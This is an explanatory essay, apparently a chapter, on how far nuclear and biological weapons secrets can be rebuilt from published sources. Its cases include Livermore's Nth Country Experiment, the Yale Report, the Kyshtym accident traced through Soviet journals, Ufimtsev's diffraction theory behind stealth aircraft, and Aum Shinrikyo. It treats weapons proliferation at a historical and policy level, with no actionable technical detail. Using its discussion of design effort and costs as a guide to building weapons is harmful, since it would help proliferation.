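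The plutonium would cost more than anything else. Henry estimated that its reactor and processing plants would cost roughly $60 million at least, based on published prices for power reactors and an American document about plutonium production. He did not subtract income from selling electricity, and he assumed that the country would buy whatever equipment it could on the world market. He did not estimate how long the plants would take to build, so the experiment gives no figure for how long a country would need to finish a bomb after deciding to build one.

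### Whether the design would have worked

According to *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003), the Energy Department released a censored version of the summary report in 1995. It became widely known only in 2003, when journalists interviewed Dobson and Selden. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced Stober's account, *No Experience Necessary* (2003), by saying that three beginners "could design a working atom bomb". Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) goes further, concluding that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could do the same. It also credits the experiment to the Pentagon, although Livermore worked for the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

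The best-known evidence that the design would have worked is a remark by Frank. According to Dobson, Frank told the two designers after the last briefing at Livermore that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion. Frank was well placed to know, but Dobson was recalling a private conversation 35 years later.

In a notice inviting colleagues to a briefing on 13 December 1967, State Department official Robert Fulton wrote that the physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". Fulton had learned this at an earlier briefing, so his notice records what the laboratory was telling people but does not independently confirm it.

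Dobson and Selden gave these briefings until the summer of 1968, in the style of NBC's evening newsreaders, Huntley and Brinkley. Their audiences included the Atomic Energy Commission, Los Alamos, the Rand Corporation, the CIA and the board that coordinated the American intelligence agencies. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), civilian officials were "stunned" and scientists were not surprised, and the designers inferred from both reactions that they had succeeded. The scientists' reaction is the better evidence, since some of them knew how real weapons worked, but listening to a talk does not test a design. The declassified papers do not record the CIA's reaction.

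Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, checked the design. Their critique, printed in the summary report, is the strongest evidence on the other side. They wrote that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with two of the designers' numbers, which declassification reviewers have deleted. They also found that the result depended heavily on a property the designers admitted they had little firm information about, and concluded that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". They thought the prediction should be more conservative because of a further problem, which is also deleted.

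In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) argued from these passages that people should stop citing the experiment as proof that bombs are easy to design. He wrote that nothing in the released report implied that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to perform as planned. American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had exploded many of them and used the results to correct their equations, experience the three beginners lacked. Wellerstein suspected that their bomb would have yielded a few kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) at most, but he called this a hunch.

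The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, so a bomb of a few kilotons could fit both Frank's loose phrase and Wellerstein's guess. In their surviving sentences, Eby and Germain criticize the prediction of the yield, but a bomb can fall well short of its predicted yield and still destroy the centre of a city. Whether such a bomb would count as a success depends on the meaning of "militarily significant", which Hudgins had left open.

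### The January 2025 release

In January 2025 the National Security Archive published a newly declassified, heavily censored copy of the 1969 report on what happened after the test. It contains the text of the briefing. In the introduction, Frank told his audiences they could say outside the room that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and that the experiment had succeeded.

This answers part of Wellerstein's objection. Within about a year of the test, Frank, an experienced weapons designer who had seen the laboratory's calculations, was calling the experiment a success in front of other experts, including those at Los Alamos, so the claim no longer rests on Dobson's memory. But Frank had helped to run the experiment, and the uncensored text does not include the yield he counted as success. On all the evidence, the device would probably have exploded with considerable force,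 though perhaps not the force its designers expected.

The release also makes the story of Frank's remark less clear. In the 2003 interviews, the designers said that they hadn't known whether the bomb would work until after their final briefing. Yet Dobson and colleagues state that the two men received their test results before the laboratory questioned them further, and the briefing included a section on what they had learned from the results. Perhaps the results came as simulated measurements, and Frank was the first to tell them plainly whether the bomb would work. The report also describes open discussions with the laboratory's staff in September 1968, which would have been a natural occasion for his remark.

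Most of the information a reader would want is still withheld. The designers and the laboratory answered a list of nearly a hundred questions, but reviewers left in only some of the questions and few of the answers. The remaining questions include what the designers would now tell their spies to steal and whether any published document had been particularly misleading. The National Security Archive has appealed the deletions, arguing that the Energy Department may have withheld information it had already released in the summary report.

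### Help and handicaps

The designers were new to the subject but more capable than most physicists. At a briefing, Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore hired selectively, especially when choosing research fellows, and looked for people who had shown that they could work independently. Frank put the three in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. A poor country might have few physicists that good, and a clandestine group might have none. Wellerstein doubted that even these three had the right mix of skills, and thought that three more senior physicists who knew some engineering and chemistry would have been better suited.

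The designers knew that a bomb was possible, which the scientists at wartime Los Alamos had not known. They also had twenty years of later publications on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. Selden described going through the library subject by subject and stumbling on useful articles. Dobson said that such material greatly reduced the number of preliminary experiments they would have needed. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, some of it came from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for spreading civilian nuclear technology.

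Livermore's help is the hardest advantage to allow for. When the designers asked for an experiment, some of the world's best weapons specialists gave them an answer. The specialists were supposed to use only published methods, but they knew how real bombs behaved and could recognise an implausible result. A new nuclear state would have to build its own apparatus, run the experiment and decide for itself whether to trust the result.

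Other conditions made the task harder than it would be for a real country. The designers could not argue their ideas through with colleagues, which Frank considered a serious loss. They spent much of their time wording requests and interpreting the replies. Early on, they put off some questions and never asked others because they did not want to look foolish. A government would also have employed more than two or three people and might have had them work full-time.

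A government might also have chosen a different bomb. The designers picked the harder of the two types used in 1945, partly because they found the problem more appealing, and said they could have submitted the easier one much sooner. Eby and Germain remarked that a government might care less about interesting physics than about quick results. Three person-years may therefore be too high an estimate of the design work for a state in a hurry.

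No one can calculate the net effect of these advantages and handicaps. Livermore ran the experiment once, with one team. Its success shows that such a team can produce a design, but not how many similar teams would fail.

### The premises it tests

The experiment supports the first premise, that outsiders can work out the key insight from the open literature, but less directly than the hydrogen bomb histories do, because the basic ideas of the atomic bomb were already in print by 1964. Of the five layers of a secret, the designers started with feasibility, the approach and the outline of the mechanism. They turned these into a detailed design with exact values, which took most of their time.

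They also could not tell how accurate their values were. They believed their design was credible without a test, and the specialists who had the laboratory's programs disagreed about the yield. A real Nth country, without Eby and Germain, would have to explode a bomb to find out or rely on one whose performance it could not predict.

The result does not extend to the hydrogen bomb either. The designers wrote that they saw no way to produce a credible thermonuclear design without testing, though they said further study might change their minds. In the same report, written in December 1966, they predicted from news reports that China might test a thermonuclear weapon within about a year, and China did so six months later.

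The experiment tests the second premise, that the insight and ordinary competence are enough to build with, only for the work that can be done on paper. Hudgins's rule about materials assumed away the manufacturing, where tacit knowledge matters most. Frank said in his briefings that many people after the war had imagined a secret that could be passed to another country on a few sheets of paper, whereas most technical people thought that knowledge and understanding were much harder to transfer.

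The experiment did not test the third premise because the designers did not have to hide their work. They had to avoid learning secrets, but they could request computer time, search a large technical library and work in a guarded laboratory without arousing suspicion.

The experiment suggests that keeping bomb designs secret would not by itself hold back a state with good physicists for very long. The Energy Department evidently still sees some value in secrecy. Burr thinks the department's reviewers deleted the reading list and the conclusions because they did not want to make anyone more confident of designing a bomb. Every item on the list was public, but the list would spare a newcomer much of the search and show which sources the designers had used.

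Livermore designed the exercise to learn about states. Dobson and Selden later thought it was also a warning about terrorists. Wellerstein doubts this, because a group that would settle for a much smaller explosion would have no reason to attempt such a complicated design. States and terrorists also differ in how much they are willing to spend. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History cites the political scientist John Mueller, who reports that al-Qaeda allegedly set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons.

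### The student designs of the 1970s

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a physics undergraduate at Princeton, set out to show that one student could design a crude atomic bomb alone. He had read Ted Taylor, a former Los Alamos weapons designer, who argued that fissile material was the only real barrier to building one. Phillips worked from declassified reports and basic physics, but he also telephoned companies under false pretences, so his sources went beyond the open literature. Lange recalls in *Rally 'Round the Cannon* that Phillips guessed at one part of the design he could not find. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him an A.

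The press made Phillips famous as the "A-Bomb Kid", and people at Princeton argued for months over whether his bomb would work. Dyson later wrote that the sketch was too rough for the question to have any meaning. He was frightened by how quickly and easily a twenty-year-old had gathered the information.

The Harvard Crimson's 1979 editorial *ABC's of Bombs* said that three undergraduates had independently designed "workable" atomic bombs, but it offered no evidence that any of them would have worked. One of the three was a Harvard student with a B-minus in a physics course, presumably Dimitri Rotow, whose design Wellerstein mentions together with Phillips's. The editorial concluded that the government should control fissile material because it could not control knowledge, which may be sound policy.

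If the students' designs were sound, they would be more worrying than Livermore's, because the students had less training and no weapons laboratory to help them. Phillips described himself as a below-average physics student. But the public record contains no calculation like Eby and Germain's of how his bomb or Rotow's would have performed. Nor did anyone supervise what the students read or whom they asked. The Harvard Crimson also reported that the government had classified the students' designs, but this is not evidence that they were good, because the Atomic Energy Act makes bomb designs secret from their creation, whether or not they would work.

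## How agencies have rebuilt secrets from public sources

The Livermore physicists read the open literature to learn how to make something. Intelligence agencies more often read it to learn what another country has or has done. They may combine scattered facts, such as where an army keeps its units, or try to establish that a hidden event took place. Occasionally they find a technical idea that their own engineers can use. These tasks differ considerably in difficulty, and success at one is weak evidence that an agency can do the others.

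### The Yale Report

In 1951 the CIA paid a group of Yale academics to find out how much a foreign reader could learn about the American armed forces, largely to win an argument inside the government. National intelligence estimates were new, and the CIA's Sherman Kent recalled in *The Yale Report* that the officers the military services sent to help write them did not want to discuss an enemy's intentions, which they regarded as a commander's business. They also thought that intelligence should not concern itself with American forces, even when the question was whether the Soviet Union would attack American-occupied Japan.

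William Langer, the Harvard historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, argued that judging the Kremlin's intentions required knowing how strong it thought the United States was. In June he asked for money to have outsiders write an imaginary Soviet estimate of American forces. Sherman Kent, Langer's deputy and later his successor, had earned his doctorate at Yale and taught history there, according to the introduction to Kent's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994).

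William Dunham, a senior Yale historian, recruited 15 researchers from his own department and six others, including classics and English. A few had served in naval intelligence during the war, but Dunham had no time to look for military specialists. The group used only unclassified printed sources. They started in late June and finished by 1 September, after 99 person-weeks of work.

Their report was 627 pages long. They located some 251 army units, from an infantry division in Germany to a gun battalion in the Panama Canal Zone, and devoted 222 pages to the Air Force. They also correctly identified the first Navy unit able to deliver an atomic bomb, a fact the Navy had classified as secret.

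After quickly going over the conclusions with one of the researchers, Kent guessed that the public record contained enough to reconstruct almost the whole organisation and deployment of American forces, and that the report was about 90 percent correct. He passed these guesses to the CIA's director, Walter Bedell Smith, at a party. People have quoted the 90 percent figure ever since, but Kent describes no item-by-item check behind it.

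The figure had changed by the time the public heard it. On 24 September President Truman signed an executive order that extended military-style protection to secrets held by civilian agencies. He told reporters on 4 October that he had not signed it until he got the Yale survey, which he said had found that "95 percent of all of our information was public property". A little later he said that newspapers and "slick magazines" had revealed 95 percent of the country's secret information. Kent had guessed how much of the report was right, but Truman was describing the share of the country's secrets that had got out, which nobody had measured.

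Truman also blamed the wrong people, since most of the material came from official and semi-official releases by the defence establishment and much less came from the press. Officials testified to Congress, the services advertised their new weapons to attract recruits and outdo one another, and contractors boasted in trade journals. The White House soon had to clarify that people could safely publish what responsible officials gave them. The order stayed in force for two years and, in Kent's view, had little visible effect.

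### When harmless facts add up

Truman's alarm rested on the idea that facts which are harmless one by one can add up to a secret. Kent compared this to telling someone that 2+1+X=5, which makes X easy to find. American officials have long applied this reasoning to their own files. A 2009 executive order, for example, allowed them to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they revealed something they did not reveal separately. The Energy Department seems to have reasoned the same way when it refused to release the Livermore reading list.

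The arithmetic is easy only when a single number is missing. One of the Yale researchers, a physicist with no background in nuclear weapons, tried to estimate how many atomic bombs the United States had, which was among the government's most closely guarded secrets. He used the Smyth Report, an article by the British physicist John Cockcroft, some popular science journals and *The New York Times* to estimate how fast the country had been producing fissile material since 1945, and then how many bombs it could have made. His answer was between 600 and 2,400, and probably about 1,500 bombs of the Hiroshima size.

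The government has since declassified the 1951 number, which was 438. The physicist's preferred figure was more than three times that, and even the bottom of his range was more than a third too high. A reader in Moscow who trusted his estimate would have badly overrated American strength in the first years of the Korean War.

Some twenty years later, an official who knew the true number reviewed the estimate for Kent. He called the error unnecessary, because the physicist had missed two public clues. One was the operating power of the plutonium reactors at Hanford, which a Soviet agent had obtained and a Canadian royal commission then printed in a report on the spy ring. The other was in the Atomic Energy Commission's reports to Congress. The official said that an outsider with both clues and more expertise in isotope separation and bomb design could have worked out the stockpile precisely.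 Kent thought the Soviets very probably had done so.

But the official already knew the answer, so he could see which two clues led to it. An analyst in 1951 would have seen the same figures among thousands of others and could not have checked the result. The official may well be right that somebody could have worked it out, but the only person known to have tried got it wrong, and Kent does not mention anyone giving the clues to a second physicist to see whether he would do better.

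The method also depends on how much the other side publishes. The Yale group wrote 39 pages on American biological weapons, even though they overlooked the War Department's own public summary of the programme. In 1948, the combined intelligence services of the United States and Britain reported that, after looking into Soviet biological and chemical weapons, they knew virtually nothing about them.

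### The accident in the Urals

Soviet publications revealed more than the censors realised. On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium works near the town of Kyshtym in the southern Urals. The tank's cooling had failed, and the waste had dried out and overheated. According to the Environment & Society Portal, the authorities evacuated and demolished more than 20 villages, home to over 11,000 people, without official explanation.

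Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist living in exile in Britain, mentioned the accident in a 1976 *New Scientist* article, then searched Soviet scientific journals for proof. Soran and Stillman (1982) describe his reasoning in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*. He expected that ecologists would take the chance to study a large area of contaminated land, so he looked for published field research on radioactivity in wild plants and animals. The papers omitted the study locations, but Medvedev could infer them from the species listed.

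Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government laboratory in Tennessee, took up the search after Medvedev visited them. Stanley Auerbach, a team member, explained their method to American regulators in May 1979, in a briefing transcribed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979). They had found at least 115 relevant articles, published in many journals over about ten years. The Soviet authors mentioned only an "experimentally contaminated" area or a single treatment, and only one of them named the province. But they listed trees, animals, lakes and soils, and only one part of the Soviet Union had that combination.

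The team could also tell that the contamination was not a deliberate experiment. The Soviet researchers had collected 21 contaminated deer, and a deer population large enough to supply that many needs a great deal of land. Some of the contaminated lakes covered many square kilometres. The levels of radioactive strontium were far higher than any ecologist would have produced on purpose.

To find the cause, the team compared strontium with caesium. Fission produces the two with roughly equal radioactivity, but some Soviet samples had about a hundred times more strontium than caesium. Someone must have removed the caesium first, which suggested waste from a chemical plant rather than a reactor accident or a bomb. Soviet censors had removed the place and the cause but left in the deer and the measurements, presumably because no single paper revealed much.

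Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach (1980), at Oak Ridge, concluded in *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* that the Soviet ecology papers appeared to confirm the accident. As quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'*, they placed it within 50 kilometres of the town of Kasli in the winter of 1957 to 1958, and thought the most likely cause was a chemical explosion of waste from a military plutonium site. Soviet officials described the accident in 1989. The Oak Ridge team had been right about the place and cause, but wrong about the date by a few months. Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995), in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*, compared the outsiders' hypotheses with the Russian data and found that they agreed qualitatively with the data.

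The numbers were less reliable. Medvedev calculated that one lake held a billion curies of strontium (a curie is a unit of radioactivity), while the Oak Ridge team put it at no more than a million. Auerbach pointed out that a billion curies was more than the United States had in its waste tanks at Hanford after decades of military production, and that the Soviet Union did not have enough reactors in 1957 to make that much. Medvedev was not an engineer and had assumed, among other things, that everything that fell on the surrounding land had washed into the lake.

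Readers also could not learn from the journals how many people had been hurt. Medvedev wrote that hundreds had died. *Search of the Russian scientific literature*, a technical report that covered Soviet medical papers and underground writings, found only what appeared to be ordinary radiation overdoses at work or in treatment. That could have meant that few people were seriously injured, or that the censors were stricter with doctors than with ecologists. Later health records point to a smaller toll than Medvedev's, at least in the long run. Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) cites a Russian study that attributed only 27 of 1,426 cancers in the exposed population to the accident.

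### Experts who read the same papers and disagreed

In 1979 William Stratton and three colleagues at Los Alamos looked at the same evidence and rejected Medvedev's explanation. They wrote in *Science* that an exploding waste tank was "most improbable", since engineers know exactly how much heat such waste gives off and can design ways to remove it. The scientists suggested fallout from Soviet bomb tests instead, although the test site was more than a thousand miles to the north. They also doubted that a disaster on this scale could have gone almost unmentioned for twenty years.

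Danny Stillman, one of the four, returned to the subject three years later with Diane Soran in a report for the Energy Department. They accepted that there was a contaminated area but blamed years of careless dumping, "embellished by rumor". They had evidence beyond the journals, including accounts from people who had lived or served nearby. But they assumed that Mayak was closely modelled on Hanford and filled the gaps in their evidence with what they knew of the American plant. They were right that Mayak had contaminated the nearby Techa River, but that did not rule out an explosion as well.

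Understanding Society argues that the Los Alamos scientists knew how a competent organisation would store the waste and assumed the Soviets had done so. The Energy Department had made the same mistake. In January 1978 Dale Myers, one of its under secretaries, wrote to a congressman that the department's safety studies had been "unable to conceive of a credible accident" caused by exploding waste, and that Soviet practice had presumably been similar. The letter is in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*.

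The department may also have preferred the reassuring answer. Soran and Stillman wrote that Medvedev's allegations bore heavily on how the United States should dispose of its own waste. According to the Environment & Society Portal, the CIA had a clear picture of the accident by 1960 and kept it from the public to protect the nuclear industry. But Kabakchi and colleagues say that Western intelligence services knew nothing of an accident this large.

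The CIA reports released in 1977 fit neither version well. In a 1959 report, an informant described an unspecified accident at Kasli in the winter of 1957 and said that shops in a nearby city then closed as a precaution against contaminated food. In a 1961 report, a source dated an explosion at Kyshtym to March 1958 but did not know whether it was nuclear or chemical. The CIA had therefore heard of an accident long before Medvedev wrote about one, and it may have known more, since it withheld 15 other documents in full.

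All of these readers already suspected something when they turned to the journals. Medvedev was looking for evidence of an accident he already believed had happened. The Oak Ridge team started from his article and also used released CIA reports and accounts of former Soviet citizens. When a commissioner asked Auerbach whether he had seen other intelligence on the accident, Auerbach said the question was very difficult for him to address, but he denied that any such knowledge had altered his briefing.

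The Soviet papers had been appearing since the 1960s, but apparently no Western scientist had publicly drawn the conclusion from them before Medvedev. The case is good evidence that readers can confirm and locate a hidden event they already suspect, but much weaker evidence that they would have discovered it from the journals alone.

### A Soviet theory and an American aircraft

In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, a book on how electromagnetic waves, such as radar, scatter from solid objects. The Soviet authorities did not keep it secret. The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division had it translated in the early 1970s and did not classify the translation either.

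When radar waves strike a metal surface, they set up electric currents, which send some of the waves back. An older method of calculating this reflection, physical optics, treated the currents as uniform. According to IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction*, Ufimtsev added the contribution of the irregular currents, such as those near edges, which made calculations of an object's reflection much more accurate.

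Denys Overholser, an engineer at the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secretive design division, was already trying to predict how aircraft would appear on radar, and he saw that he could use Ufimtsev's theory. If engineers could calculate the reflection from a shape, they could search for a shape that reflected very little back to the radar before they built anything. Ben Rich, who headed the Skunk Works, called Ufimtsev's work "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology". Lockheed's demonstrator, Have Blue, flew in December 1977, and the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, followed in 1981.

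The Americans found a use for an idea that the Soviet Union had allowed to be published, perhaps because it did not see the use itself. They were not reconstructing a Soviet secret, because the Soviet Union had no such aircraft to hide. A government that wants to withhold dangerous ideas has to recognise them before publication, and in this case the military value became obvious only when somebody tried to build the aircraft.

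The case shows that outsiders can find a key insight in the open literature, though Ufimtsev supplied only part of what a stealth designer needed to know. It is not evidence that ordinary competence would have been enough to build with that insight, because Lockheed had experienced aircraft designers, radar test ranges, government money and a team already working on the problem. Anyone with access to a good technical library could have read the book, but for years the only people known to have used it to build an aircraft were among the best-equipped in the world.

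### Clear Vision, Jefferson and Bacchus

American agencies have also tried to find out what others could do by doing it themselves. On 4 September 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad of *The New York Times* disclosed three secret biological projects that the government described as defensive. Other countries had known nothing about them.

The CIA began a project called Clear Vision in 1997 to find out how well a small Soviet-designed germ bomb would work, partly because it feared that other countries might acquire one. The agency had a replica built and tested. The detailed results are still secret, but officials said the replica lacked a fuse and other parts a working weapon would need.

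Under Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, planned to reproduce a genetically altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported in a scientific journal. American officials had tried and failed to get a sample, and the agency wanted to test whether the vaccine given to American troops still protected against the strain. The plan was awaiting final approval when the newspaper revealed it, and the outcome is not public.

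Bacchus was a project of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which handles defence against weapons of mass destruction. It tested whether a small group could set up a germ factory with commercially available equipment, and whether anyone would notice the signs. The team built a small plant at the government's Nevada test site and, according to the reporters, made a harmless substitute for anthrax.

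The dispute over these projects was about whether they complied with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The treaty bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. A separate clause bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. The clause on germs allows some defensive research, so the government could defend Jefferson and Bacchus by arguing that they were protective and used small amounts or harmless substitutes.

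Clear Vision was harder to defend because the clause on weapons has no explicit exception for protective work. Some American officials argued that building even a model bomb broke the ban. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House replied that the work was defensive and therefore legal. They could point to the words "for hostile purposes", because nobody planned to use the replica on an enemy. Their critics could answer that the replica copied a bomb designed for hostile use, and that any government could describe its own bomb as a study of someone else's.

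The secrecy added to the legal doubts, because members of the treaty had agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their biological defence programmes and the United States had not declared these projects. In July 2001 it had also rejected a draft agreement on inspections. Supporters had a reasonable case that a government cannot prepare for a weapon it does not understand, and that publishing the results would show an enemy where the defences were weak. But foreign analysts can observe buildings, purchases and experiments, not intentions. If American analysts had discovered a hidden germ factory and a replica bomb in another country, they would probably not have accepted that the work was defensive.

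### What the insiders already knew

Bacchus is the closest of the three to a reconstruction exercise, but its success does not prove that terrorists could do the same, though officials could easily read it that way. The team worked for a defence agency on a guarded government site, so they did not have to fear arrest, hide from their neighbours or worry that a colleague would inform on them. They also used a harmless organism, so a mistake would not have killed them. The Clear Vision team had the support of an intelligence agency and knew that Soviet engineers had thought the design worth having.

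Insiders have a subtler advantage when they search the literature. They know an answer exists, and often roughly what it looks like, so they can ignore most of what they read and stop when they reach it. A specialist who has seen the secret may sincerely believe that a paper makes it obvious, just as Kent's official believed that two published clues revealed the size of the stockpile. The Livermore committee tried to guard against this by communicating with its three physicists only in writing.

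Outsiders can read good evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion, as the Los Alamos scientists did about the Urals. They were experts and had read the relevant papers, but they changed their minds only after ten years, because of Soviet records rather than anything in the open literature. A group that is building a technology cannot wait for its rival's archives to open before correcting its mistakes.

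As with the hydrogen bomb, most of the failures are missing from the record. Historians are unlikely to write about an analyst who read a hundred ecology journals and found no sign of an accident, or about engineers who translated a foreign textbook and had no use for it.

The Yale exercise may instead understate what a large state could learn from public sources. Kent thought a few dozen specialists with more time and money could have produced something far more alarming than Dunham's historians and classicists did in a summer. The Soviet Union could afford such a staff, and it had spies to check the results. A company or a small clandestine group would be more like the Yale physicist, who had a good library and sound general training but nobody to tell him that his number was wrong.

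## Skill that papers do not convey, and whether AI models supply it

A group that has the key insight still has to build the technology, and published research helps only with work that someone has written down. The second premise holds that ordinary competence is enough for the rest. The Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made the best-known case against this premise in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that nuclear weapons depend so much on tacit knowledge that the world could, in a qualified sense, uninvent them.

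### The case for uninvention

A standard example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle, which nobody teaches a child with a list of instructions. Such skills can die out. If nuclear weapons designers stopped work for long enough, perhaps two generations, everyone who knew how to make the weapons would be gone, and their successors would have to reinvent the bomb even with all the old papers.

This argument holds only if bomb-making depends on such skill, so MacKenzie and Spinardi looked first at wartime Los Alamos. In *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the article, MacKenzie recounts that the physicists had essentially completed the idea of the bomb by early 1943 and expected the rest to be easy. Oppenheimer had thought that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 18 scientists,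 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had considered details.

The growth of Los Alamos shows that nuclear physics was not enough, but it does not show that the missing knowledge was tacit. Some of it may have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering, as MacKenzie and Spinardi admit. They therefore also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, who told them that even the best computer programs only approximated a nuclear explosion. Designers called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it. They used judgement to decide which results to trust, and they learned it from senior colleagues and from tests. A new designer took five years to become useful, and in the late 1980s the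 United States had only about fifty good ones. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but couldn't.

These witnesses had a motive for stressing judgement, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the need for judgement was an argument against one. MacKenzie replies that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement either. A more serious problem is that most of the witnesses had spent their careers on compact weapons that work only within narrow margins. A newcomer's first bomb would probably be larger and have wider margins, so their experience is a weaker guide to what a newcomer needs.

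The spread of the bomb is better evidence about newcomers. The Soviet Union had a full description of a working bomb from Fuchs, but copying it took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. If documents were enough, the Soviets should have finished much sooner than the inventors did. Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people, faced questions about why he needed so many, and ended up needing many times that number.

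More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they compiled a manual from memory that they hoped would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work". The British bomb project still took five years. Early plans for a British atomic research establishment had assumed a staff of under 400, but by 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. According to American officials, Pakistan received a detailed and proven bomb design from China and still needed several years to master it.

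Livermore's early history also suggests that written records don't convey all the skill needed to design a weapon. When the laboratory opened in 1952, its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but few of them had ever designed a weapon. Their first two tests fizzled, the first so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterwards.

But Livermore had avoided copying Los Alamos and had tried unusual designs. The first tests of the other nuclear states all seem to have succeeded, including those of France and China, whose designers had little or no contact with anyone who had built a bomb. Most of these countries were designing their bombs while building plants for fissile material, so nobody can tell how much of the delay came from design. The Nth Country Experiment, which took three person-years of work on paper, suggests that design accounted for a small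 part of the delay. The record supports the claim that copying a bomb is hard work, but it contains no clear case of a state that had the material and a competent staff and failed only because it lacked skill.

### Buying, hiring and making do

Iraq comes closest to such a case. Its programme began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money, a thorough search of the literature and, later, a great deal of equipment from Western companies. When international inspectors dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, they found at least five bomb designs, each an improvement on the last, but no finished one. MacKenzie quotes a judgement that the programme's "nuclear Achilles heel" was its lack of skilled personnel. But Iraq had not made enough fissile material for a bomb either, partly because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981. The shortage of skill hurt both bomb design and the production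 of fissile material, and we cannot tell from this case which would have held Iraq back longer.

Iraq is also the best available evidence that later programmes still need skill, even though they can buy some of what the pioneers had to invent. Buying equipment does sometimes reduce the skill needed. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. The Iraqis bought machines too, but they still had to develop much of the technology themselves and learn to use what they had bought. Dennis is similarly doubtful about the complete bomb-making system that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised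 Libya, because it is unclear who in Libya could have operated it.

A programme can also hire people who have the skill. In the 1930s, physicists trying to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often failed until they brought in someone from the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it, although Berkeley had published many papers on the machine. Dennis thinks Iran did something similar when it apparently brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach one specialised part of the work. Skill can also come from civilian industry, as in South Africa, where foreign help with nuclear power made engineers and technicians more competent, although it was not meant for the weapons programme.

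People can also relearn a skill if they can fail and try again. Livermore had its first successful test in March 1955, two years after its first fizzle, and by 1956 it was beginning to win trust as a design organisation. It could draw on American fissile material and explode one device after another, which a secret programme could hardly do.

The third objection is that a group might settle for something crude. Every well-documented programme aimed to build an arsenal, and its designers took the care that required. Ted Taylor, whose warnings inspired the Princeton student John Phillips, thought in the 1970s that ordinary equipment would be enough for a rough bomb. He later put his name to a more cautious analysis, which stressed that the work would probably go badly without people experienced in each technique. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their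 article, Mackenzie and Spinardi conceded that they had found nothing to rule out a crude device built fairly quickly by people who took short cuts. They thought South Africa had done this to some extent, though while American intelligence was watching. No small group is known to have tried it, so the objection is untested.

Dennis concludes that lacking tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, and other governments can use the extra time. This conclusion fits the cases better than the idea of uninvention does.

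Later work on the American laboratories also weakens the idea that skill is lost when the people who have it leave or die. *Repairing Credibility* (2012), by Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke, describes how weapons scientists used simulation and non-nuclear experiments to rebuild confidence in their weapons after nuclear testing ended in 1992. If an institution can replace one kind of expertise with another, skill may be more durable than MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested. But the laboratories had large budgets and still employed veterans of the testing era.

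### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a rich, determined non-state group seeking biological and chemical weapons. It pursued both in the first half of the 1990s and had thousands of followers, some with scientific training. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reconstructed the programmes partly from interviews with imprisoned members.

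The biological programme failed. The sect tried to produce two well-known agents, botulinum toxin and anthrax, and made several attempts to release them, but caused no known deaths. Scientists later identified the anthrax from a 1993 release in Tokyo as a vaccine strain that was harmless to people. The sect's chief biologist had been a graduate student in virology, but neither agent is a virus. Danzig and colleagues attribute much of the failure to missing tacit knowledge, but they also blame the organisation. The leader gave projects to people he favoured, and secrecy kept the sect from consulting outsiders who could have pointed out its biologists' mistakes.

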